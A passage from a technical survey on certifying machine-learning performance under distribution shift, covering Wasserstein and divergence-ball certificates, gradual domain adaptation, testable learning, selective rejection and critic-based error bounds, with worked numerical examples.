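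With high probability, the dual formula's value at that γ plus a sampling term then bounds the loss on every distribution within ρ of the source.

On the MNIST handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images at the chosen γ, and the network classified at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. The certified loss that Sinha and colleagues plot is above the estimated worst-case test loss and nearly equal to it near the radius reached in training. They leave the sampling term out of the plot, so the plotted bound holds for distributions within ρ of the training sample but not for every distribution within ρ of the source. They warn that the full bounds may be too large for use in security-critical applications. The plotted bound is also on a surrogate loss, so it doesn't directly guarantee a level of accuracy.

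Kumar and colleagues do certify accuracy, but for a much narrower set of targets. They assume that labels stay the same and that every target image is a recoloured source image. The distance between two images is the size of the recolouring, measured in doublings of the red, green and blue channels, and it is infinite if no recolouring turns one into the other. Doubling the red in every image is a shift of 1, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 38 percentage points if the noise in the colour settings has a standard deviation of 1.

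A different form of randomisation, in which the model picks one colour channel at random and classifies the image from that alone, does much better. Recolouring multiplies a whole channel by a constant, and rescaling the channel to a fixed maximum cancels this. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore 87.1% for every colour shift, however large. This guarantee comes from the model's insensitivity to a known kind of change, and the certificate guarantees nothing for a camera that also blurs its images. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather or facial expressions.

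*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a certificate that needs no access to the model's internals. It requires a bounded loss and a target distribution within a known Hellinger distance of the source. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no inputs in common, so unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when the target contains inputs absent from the source.

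For the zero-one loss, one can work out the worst case over a Hellinger ball from the source error e and the radius ρ alone. Until it reaches 100%, it is

sin²( arcsin √e + arccos(1 − ρ²) ).

Suppose 10% of the target consists of entirely new inputs and the rest looks like the source. The Hellinger distance is then about 0.23, and a model with a source error of 2% has a certified error of about 20%. Someone who knew exactly which inputs were new could bound the error at 11.8%, even assuming the model got all of them wrong. If all the inputs are new, as with scans from a different machine, the distance is 1 and the certified error is 100% for every model. A small change to every image therefore raises the certified error as much as replacing the images with something unrelated.

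### Certificates in representation space

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) places the Wasserstein ball around the network's internal representations instead of its inputs. Its method, Cert-DG, uses the layer just before the final classification step. Only a linear map and a simple loss remain after that layer, so the worst case is much easier to compute. Cert-DG keeps labels fixed and measures distance in units of the distance to the nearest distribution on which the model gets every example wrong.

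Mehra and colleagues trained models on digits rotated by 0° and 15° and tested them at larger angles. They trained other models on cartoons and sketches and tested them on photographs. The table compares the cross-entropy on each target with the certified value at that target's distance. "Matching" reduces the Wasserstein distance between the training domains' representations, and "robust" adds robust training with the largest radius they tried.

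| Target | Training | Accuracy (%) | Actual loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at 30° | Matching | 92.1 | 0.26 | 1.87 |
| Digits at 30° | Matching, robust | 86.9 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Digits at 45° | Matching | 65.6 | 1.21 | 3.76 |
| Digits at 45° | Matching, robust | 54.5 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| Photographs | Matching | 91.6 | 0.35 | 2.14 |
| Photographs | Matching, robust | 89.4 | 0.48 | 1.27 |

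A model that ignores the image and gives every label the same probability has a loss of 2.30 on the ten digits and 1.95 on the seven picture classes, whatever the target. Without robust training, the certified loss is higher than this for the digits at 45° and for the photographs. Robust training brings all three certificates below that level, but it increases the actual loss and lowers accuracy on all three targets. None of the certificates gives a useful bound on the error rate, since dividing even the lowest, 0.87, by log 2 gives 126%.

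Mehra and colleagues measured distance between representations because certificates in input space were vacuous. A model trained on digits rotated by up to 60° was about 95% accurate at 75°, but in input space the digits at 75° were roughly five times as far from the training data as the nearest distribution on which the model misclassifies every example. Training can bring the representations of different domains much closer together than the images are.

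But distances between representations are hard to interpret in terms of real inputs. If the encoder can stretch distances by a factor of up to G, a certificate for a radius ρ in representation space covers every input shift up to ρ/G. With G = 1,000, a radius of 1 guarantees coverage only for input shifts up to 0.001, so a large Lipschitz constant is still a problem. The unit of distance also depends on the model, so two models with the same normalised radius may be protected against quite different sets of images.

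The ball may contain representations that no input produces, which would make the certificate too pessimistic. Mehra and colleagues checked this on the rotated digits by restricting the adversary to representations of pixel arrays, and the certified losses changed very little. The check allowed any pixel array, whether or not it looked like a digit, so most of the pessimism caused by unrealistic images could remain.

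Choosing the radius is no easier in representation space. In the interval example of Zhao and colleagues, unlabelled data would suggest a radius of 0, but any predictor that makes no errors on the source misclassifies the entire target.

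## Which added assumptions make a guarantee possible?

In the impossibility proofs, two possible targets have the same inputs but opposite labels, and the learner cannot tell which one is real. An added assumption makes a guarantee possible by ruling one of them out. For most of the assumptions below, a learner with source labels and target inputs can sometimes disprove the assumption but can never confirm it.

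### Labels that change slowly with the input

For inputs that never repeat, covariate shift becomes useful if similar inputs also have similar label probabilities. Suppose the probability of illness changes by at most A per unit of distance between scans, and let W be the Wasserstein distance between the source and target inputs. When a plan moves some mass a distance d, at most a share A·d of it has to change its label. The cheapest plan for the inputs therefore relabels at most A·W of the mass, and the distance between the joint distributions is at most

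W + κ·A·W = (1 + κA)·W.

Ignoring sampling error, a ball of radius (1 + κA)·W contains the target. The Lipschitz bound becomes R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + L·(1 + κA)·W, and the developer can estimate everything in it except A. If A = 2 and W = 0.05, at most 10% of the mass changes its label, and the radius is 0.15 when κ = 1.

When A is below 11.5, this assumption rules out the labels in the odd-and-even example, which change from 0 to 1 over a distance of ξ = 0.087. With A = 2, label 1 would have a probability of at most 17% at any even point, so the model that always predicts 0 would have a target error of at most 17%.

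Urner's lower bound also assumes smooth labels, yet the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension. This is consistent with the smoothness bound because, in Urner's hard case, half of the source mass lies on points with the wrong label for the target and has to move at least 1/A to reach points with the right one. A·W is therefore at least ½, and the smoothness bound allows an error of 50%. Smooth labels help only when the inputs shift by much less than 1/A.

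Source data can show that a proposed value of A is wrong, for instance if two nearly identical scans reliably have different labels, but they cannot confirm that the value holds across the gaps between source and target inputs. In the odd-and-even example, the source labels look perfectly smooth because they are all 0.

### Allowing some exceptions

A sharp boundary between healthy and ill scans makes A infinite, even if few scans lie near it. Courty and colleagues allow for such a boundary in their 2017 work on joint-distribution optimal transport, using a condition called probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness.

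For two labels and the zero-one loss, the bound works as follows. Let T_h be the target inputs with the labels that model h predicts for them. Compare S with T_h using a transport cost of λ per unit of distance and 1 per change of label, where λ is a number the developer chooses. For any reference predictor h*,

R(h, T) ≤ W(S, T_h) + R(h*, S) + R(h*, T) + φ(λ).

Here φ(λ) is the share of mass that the cheapest plan moves less than 1/λ but across the decision boundary of h*.

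To see why, take a target input on which h is wrong. Either h* is wrong there too, or h and h* disagree. If they disagree, then either h* is wrong on the source example that the plan pairs with this input, the plan changes that example's label, or h* gives the two inputs different labels. Changing the label has a transport cost of 1, which the transport term already includes. If h* gives the inputs different labels, they are either at least 1/λ apart, which also has a transport cost of at least 1, or closer, in which case φ(λ) accounts for them.

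A developer can estimate W(S, T_h) from source labels and target inputs, and can train h to minimise it. If W(S, T_h) is 12%, h* has errors of 1% and 2% on the two domains, and φ(λ) is 5%, the target error is at most 20%. But R(h*, T) depends on target labels, and Redko and colleagues list this bound among those with a term that cannot be estimated. The assumption that rules out flipped labels is that some predictor does well on both domains and rarely changes its answer when an input moves a short distance. This adds a smoothness condition to the small joint error assumed by Ben-David and colleagues.

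### Labels that travel with the inputs

Lee and Raginsky assume that an unknown, invertible map turns each source input into a target input with the same label probabilities. They intend this to cover changes such as sensor drift, thermal noise or different acquisition conditions. For example, a new scanner may brighten every image without changing any patient's diagnosis.

They also assume that this map moves the source inputs onto the target inputs with as little movement as possible. Moving every labelled example along the map changes no labels, so the joint distance is at most W, the distance between the inputs. It can't be smaller than W either, so the two are equal. A developer can therefore estimate the radius without any target labels.

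The method computes the Wasserstein distance between the two samples of inputs, adds an allowance for sampling error in each, and uses the total ρ̂ as the radius for robust training. For a type-1 distance, bounded inputs in more than two dimensions and losses with slope at most L, the excess target risk is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2L·ρ̂ + sampling terms,

where the sampling terms are those given earlier for robust training, with δ/2 in place of δ. The bound has no joint-error term, but its first term can be large. With L = 1, it is about 0.66 or more for the earlier ten-dimensional samples, which average at least 0.33 apart without any shift.

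In the example with healthy patients at 0 and ill patients at 4, swapping the labels leaves the inputs unchanged. The optimal transport map then keeps every patient in place, so assuming that labels follow this map excludes the swapped target. That exclusion is wrong if the patients really did trade places. For example, suppose 0 and 4 are points in a plane and the whole population rotates by 180° around their midpoint. The labels follow the rotation, which isn't the optimal transport map. The measured distance is 0, yet a model that classified every patient correctly before the rotation now misclassifies all of them.

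The transport assumption can also contradict covariate shift. Suppose the two groups are spread out slightly so that an invertible map exists, and that 90% of the target inputs lie near 0 and 10% near 4. Under covariate shift, 10% of the target patients are ill. The optimal transport map instead carries 40% of the population from near 4 to near 0 with the label "ill", so half the target patients are ill, including 44% of those near 0. The right answer depends on whether the hospital admits different patients or measures them differently, which can't be determined from the inputs alone. The transport assumption requires each label to have the same share in both domains, so outside information about prevalence can refute it. The chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health violate this requirement.

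### Uncertainty sets narrowed by unlabelled data

An ordinary Wasserstein ball contains many distributions whose inputs look nothing like the target's. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2019) excludes them by keeping only the distributions in the ball whose inputs match the unlabelled data and whose label shares lie within given limits.

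The earlier scanner example shows how much this can help. Every scan is 0.5 from the threshold in lesion size, and the new scanner adds 0.3 to the brightness. Suppose the distance is the change in brightness plus the change in size, the labels are fixed, and the radius is 0.35. Over the full ball, the adversary can use the whole radius to change size and move 0.35/0.5 = 70% of the scans across the threshold. If the inputs must match the new scans, the change in brightness uses 0.3 of the radius. To create an error, the adversary must then put an ill patient's label on a scan with a small lesion, or the reverse, which means moving mass a distance of 1. The remaining 0.05 allows an error of only 5%.

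Frogner and colleagues prove a duality theorem for this set. Leaving out the limits on label shares, the worst-case loss is the minimum, over γ ≥ 0 and one number βᵢ for each labelled example zᵢ, of

γρ + average of βᵢ + E[ max over y and i of ( ℓ(h(x), y) − γ·c((x, y), zᵢ) − βᵢ ) ],

with x drawn from the unlabelled inputs. For each input, the adversary chooses a label y and a labelled example from which the mass comes. The βᵢ act as prices that stop the adversary from drawing too much mass from any one example. As before, any choice of γ and βᵢ gives a valid bound if the set contains the target. Using a finite number of unlabelled inputs adds an error that shrinks with the square root of that number.

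In 2019 experiments, Frogner and colleagues trained logistic regression on 14 datasets with up to 1,000 labelled examples. They set the radius to the smallest value at which the ball contained the full dataset. For 13 of the datasets, ordinary robust training produced a model that gave both classes equal probability, and its guarantee was vacuous, whatever the number of labelled examples. Their method, which also uses unlabelled data, gave an informative guarantee on all 14 datasets in settings where the ordinary guarantee was vacuous. But the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution, and computing the radius required all the labels.

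The duality theorem also allows the unlabelled inputs to come from another domain, provided the radius covers the joint distance. These inputs rule out implausible scans but not implausible labels. For the swapped patients at 0 and 4, the inputs match without being moved, so a radius of 4 with fixed labels still gives a certified error of 100%. A smaller radius excludes the swap only by assuming that it doesn't happen.

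Data can reveal some radii that are too small. If no distribution in the ball has the required inputs and label shares, the dual value falls without limit, which is easy to notice. For a new domain, the limits on label shares must come from outside knowledge, like the known target averages discussed earlier. In their own setting, Frogner and colleagues suggest choosing the largest radius at which the classifier remains reasonably confident. A median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled data often gave a large enough radius, but this is a rule of thumb and doesn't test a new domain's labels.

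### Two balls with different centres

*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) defines its uncertainty set as the overlap of two balls. One is centred on the source, and the other on a reference distribution that combines the target's inputs with the source's label probabilities. Both balls use the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the squared Hellinger distance instead of the Wasserstein distance.

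Suppose a model has an error of 5% in one group of patients and 25% in another. The two groups are equally common in the source, but the first makes up 90% of the target, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inputs is again 0.37. If changed label probabilities add at most 0.02, the target lies within 0.39 of the source and within 0.02 of the reference distribution. The ball around the source certifies an error of at most 53%. The model's error on the reference distribution is 7%, and the ball around that distribution certifies an error of at most 13%. Since the target lies in both balls, its error is at most 13%.

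The method doesn't require covariate shift, because the ball around the reference distribution includes distributions with different label probabilities. The ball's radius limits how many labels can flip. Suppose every input had label probabilities of 90% and 10% in the source, and these swapped in the target. The divergence from the reference distribution would then be 1.76, so a radius of 0.02 allows the swap on only about 1% of inputs.

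The theory also requires overlap: every kind of input with positive probability in one domain must have positive probability in the other. Scans from a new machine that produces images unlike any in the source violate this. Even with overlap, the ratio of target to source probability can be very large for some inputs, which makes plain reweighting unstable. With two Kullback–Leibler balls, the method can weight each input by this ratio raised to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of ½, an input that is 100 times as likely in the target as in the source gets a weight of 10 instead of 100. Smaller powers keep more of the source sample in use but move the training distribution further from the target.

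The certificate is valid if the target lies in both balls. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar state that, without target labels, nobody can verify this modelling condition from the observed data.

### Several source domains

With labelled data from several hospitals, a developer can compare their labelling rules. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that the target's label probabilities are a weighted average of the sources', with the same weights for every input. Their uncertainty set contains all such averages, or only those with weights near a chosen reference. It also lets each target input move a limited distance in the network's representation space, because a small target sample may represent the domain poorly.

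If the target's inputs are known exactly and its labelling rule can be any weighted average of the sources' rules, the model's expected loss on the target is at most its largest expected loss under any single source's rule. This holds because the expected loss is linear in the weights. Suppose a model would have an error of 8% on the target's scans under one hospital's labelling rule and 15% under another's. If the target's rule is a weighted average of the two, the model's error is at most 15%.

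Suppose the target's probability of illness for each scan is a weighted average of the source hospitals' probabilities, with the same weights for every scan. Then the target cannot reverse the labels when the sources agree. If every source hospital gives a kind of scan a 90% probability of illness, so does the target. If their probabilities range from 60% to 90%, the target's must fall within that range. The target also cannot follow one hospital's rule for some scans and another's for the rest, because the weights do not change between scans.

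The method trains on a surrogate for the worst case that moves the features of a target input but keeps its label probabilities fixed. Kim and colleagues state that this surrogate is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that is true only if the averaged label probabilities don't change over the allowed movement. Suppose a model makes the same prediction everywhere, and the likely label changes from "healthy" to "ill" within the allowed distance. Moving only the features then doesn't change the loss, but moving the features and label probabilities together can raise it a lot. The paper gives no theorem on the target risk.

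In all the experiments, Kim and colleagues draw ten random subsamples from a single source domain and treat them as the "sources". On a dataset of birds photographed against misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the target group rose from 48.4% with ordinary training to 87.3%. On digits with misleading colours, it rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%. Averaging can't produce a correct rule if every subsample yields a classifier that relies on colour. Kim and colleagues chose the radii using ten labelled target images per class. Without those labels, accuracy was 83.3% on the birds and 4.9% on the digits.

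A developer with several genuine source domains, such as hospitals, can check the assumption on past cases by leaving out one hospital and testing whether an average of the other hospitals' rules fits its labels. The developer can't know whether the next hospital's rule is also such an average until that hospital supplies labels.

### Change in small steps

When a domain changes gradually, unlabelled data from the intermediate stages may be available. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, study a simple way to use this data. The current model labels the inputs from the next stage, a new model trains on those labels, and the process repeats until it reaches the target domain.

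Intermediate data let a model follow the half-turn of the two patient groups. If the population turns 30° at a time, each patient moves about 1.04 per step, less than the distance of 2 from the decision boundary, so the previous model still labels every patient correctly. The next model, trained on those labels, learns a boundary that has turned with the patients. After six steps the inputs look exactly as they did at the start, but the original model now mislabels every patient, while the latest model labels them all correctly.

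Kumar, Ma and Liang prove a bound for linear models under several conditions. The share of each label stays the same, and some linear classifier separates the labels well in every domain. Within each label, no mass needs to move further than ρ in one step, where ρ is smaller than the margin the model is trained to keep. This is a limit on the type-∞ Wasserstein distance, which is the largest distance any mass has to move. With unlimited unlabelled data and a starting loss of α₀, the loss after T steps is at most

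β^(T+1)·α₀, where β = 2/(1 − ρ/margin).

The loss here is the ramp loss, which lies between 0 and 1 and is never below the zero-one loss. A target with flipped labels can't appear in one step, because the labels would have to move further than ρ. If α₀ is 0, the bound stays 0, as in the half-turn; otherwise it more than doubles at each step.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. Their bound, for general losses and every type of Wasserstein distance, is of order

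α₀ + T·Δ + T/√n,

plus a smaller sampling term, where Δ is the average joint distance between consecutive domains and n is the number of examples per domain. The table compares the bounds for a starting loss of 1%, a margin of 1, a shift of 0.1 per step and unlimited data. For the additive bound, it uses the constant from their lemma on how much a fixed model's loss can change, which is √2 here.

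| Steps | Multiplicative bound | Additive bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 15% |
| 2 | 11% | 29% |
| 4 | 54% | 58% |
| 6 | over 100% | 86% |
| 10 | over 100% | over 100% |

The loss can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kumar, Ma and Liang construct sequences of domains in which a starting loss of 1% becomes at least 16% after ten steps and 50% after fourteen, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

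The additive bound does not show that self-training helps, because it also holds for the source model without adaptation. By the triangle inequality, the distance from source to target is at most T·Δ, so the lemma bounds the unadapted model's target loss by α₀ plus a constant times T·Δ, with no sampling terms. In the half-turn example, the additive bound exceeds 100%, while the multiplicative bound correctly gives 0.

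In 2020, Kumar, Ma and Liang trained a model to tell male from female students in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935. Its accuracy was 98% on portraits from that period and 75% on those from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised accuracy on them to 77%, and gradual self-training raised it to 84%. Wang, Li and Zhao later found on four datasets that the target error first fell and then rose as they added intermediate steps.

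*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (2022) confirms that gradual self-training is unsuitable when the gaps between domains are large. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) fills the gaps with artificial domains along the shortest Wasserstein path in a feature space. These artificial domains can't replace real intermediate data. In the half-turn example, the source and target inputs are identical, so the shortest path between them stays at the source and the artificial domains don't reveal the swap.

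Stronger assumptions about the shape of the data can stop errors from accumulating. Kumar, Ma and Liang show that if each label's inputs form a round Gaussian cloud and the first classifier is nearly optimal, self-training with unlimited data can end with the optimal classifier for the target. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) adds restrictions on the family of distributions to Wasserstein robust training. For example, suppose a developer knows that every domain consists of two equal, well-separated clouds, one for each label. The developer can then locate the clouds from unlabelled inputs and only has to work out which label belongs to which cloud. Restricting the new domain to a Wasserstein ball around the previous one is enough to determine this if the radius is too small for the labels to swap. Because the developer can locate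 and label the clouds afresh at each step, small errors in the previous boundary don't carry over.

Unlabelled data can show whether the inputs change in small steps, but not whether the labels do, because two clusters of inputs could swap labels between one step and the next. Labels from a few intermediate domains would test whether the labels also change gradually.

### A few labels from the target

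Even a few target labels can distinguish a target from its flipped version, but a small sample still leaves a lot of sampling error. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) centres the Wasserstein ball on the labelled target sample and uses source data only to shape the ball.

For linear regression, suppose a source study has produced a coefficient vector θ. The transport cost becomes infinite for any movement that changes the source model's prediction θ·x, and labels stay fixed. The adversary can therefore perturb only features that the source model ignores. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that robust training then chooses the coefficients b that minimise

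(√(mean squared error) + r·(distance from b to the line through θ))²,

where r is the square root of their radius. Ordinary Wasserstein training penalises the distance from b to zero instead. If θ = (1, 0) and b = (3, 1), the distance to zero is 3.16, but the distance to the line is only 1. With r = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.32 to 0.1.

The line through θ includes negative multiples, so a target in which every relationship has reversed also has no penalty. The source gives the direction of the coefficient vector, and the target labels determine its sign and scale. With 50 labelled patients and 1,000 features, a large radius therefore leaves essentially one number to estimate, the multiple of θ. With several source studies, the line becomes the space spanned by their coefficient vectors.

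The containment argument doesn't make this method's worst-case value a certificate. Every distribution in the ball has exactly the sample's values of θ·x and of the label, so if these vary continuously, the true target distribution is outside the ball, however large its radius. A developer who wants a guarantee can set aside some target labels and measure the finished model's error on them, as described at the start.

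*Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2026) extends the method to confidence regions for the target's coefficients. If the coefficients of later populations differ mainly in directions outside a shared representation, these regions contain them more often than standard Wasserstein regions do. Researchers can use target labels to test how well the source knowledge fits the current target, but not whether later populations will share the representation.

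### The assumptions compared

The table assumes that all labels come from the source domains unless it mentions target labels.

| Assumption | Guarantee | What data can check |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, with label probabilities that change by at most A per unit of distance | The joint distance is at most (1 + κA) times the distance between the inputs | Source labels can refute A, but not confirm it between the domains |
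| A predictor with low error on both domains that rarely changes its answer over a short move | Target error is at most a computable transport cost plus the predictor's two errors and the share of exceptions | The transport cost only |
| Labels follow the cheapest map between the inputs | Excess risk is at most 2L times the estimated radius, plus sampling terms | Known label shares can refute it |
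| The target lies in a Wasserstein ball and has the observed inputs | The worst case over a smaller set bounds the target risk | An empty set shows that the radius or the limits on label shares are wrong |
| The target lies in two divergence balls, and the domains overlap | The worst case over the overlap of the balls bounds the target risk | Overlap in part, but not whether the target lies in both balls |
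| The target's label rule is an average of the sources' rules | With known inputs, target risk is at most the largest risk under any source's rule | Only whether it held for earlier domains |
| Each label's inputs move less than the margin per step, with constant label shares and good linear classifiers throughout | Loss grows at most by a constant factor per step, and stays at zero if it starts there with unlimited data | Whether the inputs move in small steps, but not whether the labels do |
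| A few random target labels are available | Held-out labels bound the error of a fixed model | The model's error can be measured directly |

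## Can a method detect that its guarantee does not apply?

Most of the assumptions in the table above can fail without leaving any sign in the data. Some methods therefore give a guarantee only if the target passes a test, or abstain from labeling some of its inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies this idea to imitation-learning agents that can hand over to an expert when their environment has changed. It concludes from hardness results like those of Ben-David and colleagues that a guarantee for arbitrary shifts requires either assuming some structure or letting the agent decline to act in some situations.

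### Testing the target before accepting it

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The learner either rejects the target or accepts it and returns a model. It must meet two requirements:

- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, the model's target error is at most ε.
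- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the definition by rejecting everything. The definition assumes nothing about the target inputs, but it does assume that some classifier in the hypothesis class labels both domains without error. If no such classifier exists, soundness only limits the target error to a constant times the joint error λ, plus ε. The learner also has to know what kind of distribution the source inputs follow, such as a Gaussian.

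The earlier bound R(h, T) ≤ R(h, S) + D + λ suggests testing a target by measuring the discrepancy D and rejecting the target if D is large. But all known algorithms for computing D take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Testing whether the two input distributions are the same is also hard, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Klivans and colleagues instead check only the properties of the target that matter for the model.

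Their simplest algorithm is for source inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with labels separated by a flat boundary through the origin:

1. Use ERM to fit a boundary to the source labels. With enough data, its direction is within ε′ = ε^(3/2)/(10√d) of the true one.
2. Consider all boundaries whose direction is within ε′ of the fitted one.
3. For each target input, check whether all these boundaries give it the same label.
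4. Reject if more than ¾ε of the target inputs get conflicting labels. Otherwise, return the fitted boundary.

The true boundary is among those considered in step 2, so the model can be wrong only on inputs with conflicting labels. If the target inputs are also Gaussian, few of them lie close enough to the boundary to get conflicting labels, so the learner accepts. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ε′ is about 0.0003. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs about 32,000 labelled source examples and 1,100 unlabelled target inputs.

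This test can accept targets that are very far away in Wasserstein distance. Multiplying every input by ten doesn't change the label that each boundary through the origin gives it, so the test result stays the same. In 100 dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between the original and scaled inputs is then about 90. The test also rejects a nearby target if too many of its inputs lie almost exactly on the boundary.

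For other classes, such as decision trees, Klivans and colleagues compare moments, which are averages of products of input features. The learner rejects if the target's moments up to some order differ from the source's. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average over the target depends only on moments the test has checked. The guaranteed error is 32λ + ε, which is vacuous once λ exceeds about 3%.

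Some classes are much harder to test than to learn. A diagnosis based on yes-or-no symptoms is monotone if an additional symptom never changes it from "ill" to "healthy". Klivans and colleagues prove that any such tester for monotone functions of d yes-or-no features needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when d is large, even if a perfect classifier exists. With 1,000 features, that is about 10^12 examples. Ordinary learning takes time that grows roughly like 2^√d. The same lower bound on testing holds for convex sets under Gaussian inputs.

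*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the method to broad classes of nonconvex regression problems, giving the first efficient algorithms of this kind for them. For bounded source inputs, these algorithms run as fast as the best known algorithms for ordinary learning. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the known hardness results for learning with noisy labels don't carry over directly to testable learning, because those results concern learners whose error is within ε of the best possible, and the usual definition of testable learning requires less. The paper proposes a stricter definition that is at least as hard to meet as ordinary learning with noisy labels.

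Completeness also says nothing about targets whose inputs differ slightly from the source's, so a learner may reject all of them. A tolerant learner must accept whenever the two input distributions differ in at most a share θ of their mass. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a tolerant learner whose target error is at most

λ_target + (λ_source + opt)/(θ + ε) + 2θ + 2ε,

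where λ_source and λ_target are the two errors of the best shared classifier and opt is the smallest source error in the class. If θ and ε are both 0.05, λ_target is 1%, and λ_source and opt are both 0.1%, the bound is 23%. Most of that is the cost of tolerance, since 2θ + 2ε alone is 20%.

### Rejecting single inputs

A learner can also accept the target as a whole but decline to label some of its inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, require the model to mislabel only a small share of target inputs and reject only a small share of source inputs. They limit rejections on the source rather than the target because the learner sometimes has to reject most of the target.

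The Rejectron algorithm first trains a model h on the source. It then searches the class for a classifier that agrees with h on all the source examples but disagrees with it on as many target inputs as possible. It rejects every input on which the two differ, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the target. If the true labelling rule is in the class, the search considers it too, so the inputs that h gets wrong and the algorithm doesn't reject make up at most a share ε of the target sample.

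In the earlier example of points in a square, the model may predict 1 in the upper half. The rule that predicts 1 in the left half agrees with the model on the whole source and disagrees on the whole target, so Rejectron rejects every target input. Rejectron does worse on the odd and even points, where the model always predicts 0. Only one other threshold classifier makes no source errors, and it predicts 1 at the first target point. For ε below 1/6, Rejectron rejects that point and labels the other five 0. If the target labels are all 1, these five predictions are wrong, and Rejectron misses the errors because no threshold classifier produces the alternating labels.

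The developer can trade errors against rejections. For a class with VC dimension d and n examples from each domain, a target error of order ε comes with a source rejection rate of order d/(nε), up to logarithmic factors. Balancing the two makes both of order √(d/n). With d = 10 and 95% confidence, a million examples guarantee a target error of at most 6.8% and a source rejection rate of at most 3.4%. With 10,000 examples, the bounds are 57% and 29%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than logarithmic factors for every class, however many unlabelled target inputs it has. Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves an error of about d/n.

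Imperfect labels make the trade-off worse. If the best shared classifier has an error of up to η on each domain, no learner can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

The learner may still reject much of the target. The share it rejects is at most the source rejection rate plus the share of mass in which the input distributions differ, so a hospital with an entirely new scanner may get no predictions. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against the method when the training data underrepresent some group, because rejections may then be spread unevenly across groups.

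In a 2020 experiment, models trained on eight lower-case letters were tested on a mixture that was half upper-case. A simplified version of the method rejected inputs that a second classifier could distinguish from the source data. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the mixture and rejected few source letters. It also worked when half the test set consisted of near-copies of misclassified letters. SelectiveNet, which learns what to reject without seeing target inputs, failed on those copies.

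A learner that rejects single inputs can also test a whole domain by measuring the share of target inputs it rejects and rejecting the domain if that share is too high. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a reduction in the other direction. A tester that often rejects the target can distinguish target samples from source samples, and the reduction uses this to find individual inputs to reject.

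### Bounding the error with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg use a similar search for a rival classifier, but they report a number instead of rejecting anything. As described earlier, they train a critic to agree with the model on the source and disagree with it on the target. With n_S source and n_T target examples, their bound on the target error is

source error + (target disagreement − source disagreement) + √((n_S + 4n_T)·log(1/δ)/(2·n_S·n_T)).

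With 1,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 11 percentage points. With the smallest target sample tested, 68 images, it adds at least 18 points.

Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels would produce a difference no larger than the critic's. They point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a developer can't verify the assumption first and then rely on the bound.

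How often the bound held in the tests depended on whether the critic used the network's internal features or only its logits (the final scores for each class). The table compares the two kinds of critic. "Gap" is the average difference between the predicted and the true error, in percentage points.

| Version of the bound | Held, other training (%) | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial training (%) | Gap |
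|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 28.1 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Logits | 98.9 | 15.0 | 75.0 | 9.4 |
| Logits, without the sampling term | 75.6 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 6.4 |

The version that never failed was the least precise. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest monitoring the critic's training, because a critic with too few features learns much more slowly. A score based on this was roughly related to the bound's tightness, but it is only a warning sign.

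*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound by changing how it treats the region where the domains overlap. In that region, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs. Mishra and Liu assume that target disagreement there is no larger than source disagreement, and they train a classifier to estimate where the region is. In their experiments, the new bound predicted target error better than the original and remained reliable.

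### Prediction sets that widen with the radius

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels for each input and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The developer computes a score for each held-out source example, such as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true label. For 90% coverage, the threshold is roughly the score that 90% of these examples don't exceed. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the set contains the true label with probability at least 90%.

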